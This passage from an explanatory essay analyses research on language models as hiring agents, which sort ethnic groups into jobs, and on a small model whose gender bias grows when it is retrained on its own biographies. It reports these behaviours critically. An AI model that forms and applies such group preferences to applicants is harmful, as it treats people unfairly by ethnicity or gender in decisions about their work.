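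A second check has a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues asked the models to fill single vacancies with no history, pooled 400 picks per model and found index values of 0.03 to 0.23. They take these values as proof that the models had no initial leanings, because random assignment scores 0.25. But that baseline is for 40 hires, and 400 evenly divided picks would score only about 0.02 by chance. Claude without reasoning had the highest value, 0.23. It may have started with a slight leaning, although a model that rarely picks some groups would also score higher by chance. A leaning of this size is still far smaller than the 1.79 that Claude reached in the full game.

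### What changed the sorting

In every family tested, newer and larger models sorted groups into different jobs more strongly than older and smaller ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because better models follow past results more closely. A low score does not always mean fair hiring, however. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku, which puts Haiku's score slightly below that of random assignment. A model could score that low by rotating through the groups or by giving nearly every job to the same group, since the index measures which groups do which jobs but not which group gets the most jobs.

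Asking models to reason before they answered lowered the index for most of them, but the drop was often not statistically significant. Raising the temperature to 1.5 significantly changed the index for only one of the four models tested, Qwen, which still scored 0.91. Telling models to be fair, or that the city values diversity, had mixed effects, mostly smaller than those of directly rewarding diversity.

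Information about individuals helped more. In another version of the game, the models placed refugees from four small ethnic groups in Canadian cities. Telling the models each person's age lowered the index by 0.43 on average, education by 0.59, and both together by 0.70, which brought most models close to random assignment. The index stayed around 0.6 for Gemini and Claude.

Wu and colleagues also tried hair colour and tattoo shape, which should have no bearing on where someone settles well. Together they still lowered the index by 0.42, more than half as much as age and education did. Much of the effect may therefore come from having any other trait to attach a pattern to, even an irrelevant one. The index tracks only ethnic group, so a model that switched from sorting people by ethnicity to sorting them by age would appear to have improved.

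### Does sorting cost the model anything?

With a 90% success rate for everyone, every way of choosing earns an expected 36 points out of 40, so neither exploring nor sorting changes the expected score. Even a player who doesn't know the odds has little reason to look further, because a group that succeeds nine times in ten leaves almost no room for improvement. On this view, the models followed the prompt, and the experiment reveals no error of judgement.

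Bai and colleagues largely agree. They describe sorting as sensible for the person who hires but harmful for society, because it decides who becomes a doctor and who becomes a janitor. They also found that people's choices became more varied when the odds of success were lower, when participants were offered a bonus for hiring from groups they had seldom hired, and when two groups were unavailable most of the time.

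When Wu and colleagues cut the chance of success to 10%, GPT-4o came close to random assignment. All the groups were still equally good, so every strategy earned an expected 4 points and sorting, as before, did not lower the expected score. A penalty for sorting therefore cannot explain the change, so the result doesn't show that models explore when they have a reason to.

The low-success result is poor evidence that the model weighed the value of exploring, because a cruder habit would produce the same result. Suppose a model keeps hiring the same group for a kind of job until someone fails, then switches. At 90% success, a group keeps the job for ten hires on average, which is about as many vacancies of each kind as the game contains, and the first group tried has a 39% chance of filling all ten. At 10% success, a group lasts for 1.1 hires on average, so the jobs are soon spread across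 groups.

Real jobs vary in difficulty, so the researchers asked GPT-4o what share of the population could succeed at each job and used its answers, which ranged from 6% to 87%, as the odds of success. The index was then 0.82 with direct answers and 0.60 with reasoning, which is less sorting than in the original game but well above chance.

Making the groups truly different tests the objection more fairly, because exploring can then raise the score. In one experiment, each group had a 90% chance of success at one kind of job and a 75% to 85% chance at the others. Over 40 rounds, giving every job to its best group would earn three more points than hiring at random. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini named the best group for a job only 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and extending the experiment to 80 rounds did not help.

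Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to explore, but no player could have done much better. Forty rounds allow only two or three hires for each pairing of group and job, and reliably telling a 90% success rate from a 75% one takes about 100 results for each. The experiment does show that the models' sorting was no guide to real differences when they existed. An employer who concluded from such a record that Tufas make better doctors would be mistaking noise for a real difference.

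The reward for diversity supports the objection more directly. It added to each hire a bonus of

$$\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where n is the number of times the model had already hired that group for that kind of job. If each kind of job has ten vacancies, rotating through the groups earns about 27 bonus points over the game and complete sorting earns about 12. Nearly all the models except Gemini then sorted less than random assignment would. Once sorting had a price, in other words, they mostly stopped. The prompt also told them outright that the mayor would pay for variety, so the result may owe as much to following instructions as to weighing costs.

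Such a bonus is only a good idea when the groups are alike. In a version where each group really was best at one kind of job, the bonus lowered the rate of successful hires. An employer would not know in advance which situation applied.

The objection therefore rebuts the claim that the models reasoned badly, but it doesn't change the harm to applicants. How serious that harm is would depend on how employers use the models. If thousands of separate agents each formed a different accidental preference, many of these would cancel out across a labour market. But a single agent with a long memory, hiring for a large employer, would apply the same accidental preference to everyone who applied. Real employers also wait months to learn whether a hire worked out, so such an agent would have fewer and later results to generalise from.

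### Models trained on their own output

A model can also influence later versions of itself when developers train them on text or labels it produced. In the simulation by Taori and Hashimoto described earlier, a model that labelled most of its own new training photographs associated gender with activity more strongly after each round. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether something similar happens to a language model trained on its own writing.

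The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from *Bias in Bios*, with equal numbers for each of 28 occupations. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on those, repeating the process for five rounds. In one version the model continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies, and in the other it wrote new ones after seeing three real examples. After each round, the researchers had the model choose between two occupations for real biographies it had not trained on, and computed a gap score from the differences between how often it recognised women's and men's occupations. The table also gives the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns 25%.

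| Training text | Gap, continued openings | MMLU, continued openings | Gap, new biographies | MMLU, new biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | 13.2 | 42% | 13.2 | 42% |
| Own text, round 1 | 15.8 | 42% | 16.4 | 41% |
| Round 2 | 15.4 | 40% | 18.8 | 39% |
| Round 3 | 15.9 | 36% | 15.6 | 29% |
| Round 4 | 20.4 | 34% | 13.9 | 27% |
| Round 5 | 19.4 | 32% | 13.5 | 25% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of deterioration appear. The first round fits this, since the gap widened while general knowledge barely changed. But the human biographies had already raised the gap by about as much, from 10.3 to 13.2.

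When the model wrote new biographies, the gender gap peaked in the second round and then fell almost to where it began. By then the model was scoring no better than chance on the knowledge test, and its accuracy at choosing occupations had dropped from 80% to 72%. A model that recognises fewer people of either gender has less room to favour one, so the gap probably narrowed because the model had become less capable rather than fairer.

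Other measures show different trends. A general score for social bias doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 over five rounds in which the model continued text openings. The model's preference for stereotyped sentences about gender over matched alternatives fluctuated between 56% and 61%, with no clear trend. The results come from one small model and have no margins of error. They are reasonable evidence that training a model on its own text can widen a gender gap, but they only weakly suggest that the gap keeps growing.

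Whether such a loop runs away depends on how faithfully each model reproduces its training data and how much human data enters each round. Taori and Hashimoto prove that both make the loop more stable. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that each model exaggerates the bias in its training data by at most δ, and that a share h of every new training set comes from people, with the rest from the previous model. The exaggeration then builds up over the rounds, but never beyond

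$$\frac{\delta}{h}$$

If each model adds 2 percentage points and a fifth of the data is human, the total excess stays below 10 points. It stays below 4 points if half the data is human, and there is no such limit if none of it is. A developer can therefore limit the excess by marking a model's outputs so that later training can leave them out. Google researchers did this when they worried about training a translation system on its own translations.

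In the hiring game, by contrast, the results are accurate but cover only the people hired. The direction of the bias is also largely luck, whereas a model that learns from its own writing tends to start from an association it already has. Adding human-written text would not correct a hiring agent's impression of a group it has stopped hiring. The agent would need results for members of that group, so someone would have to hire them.
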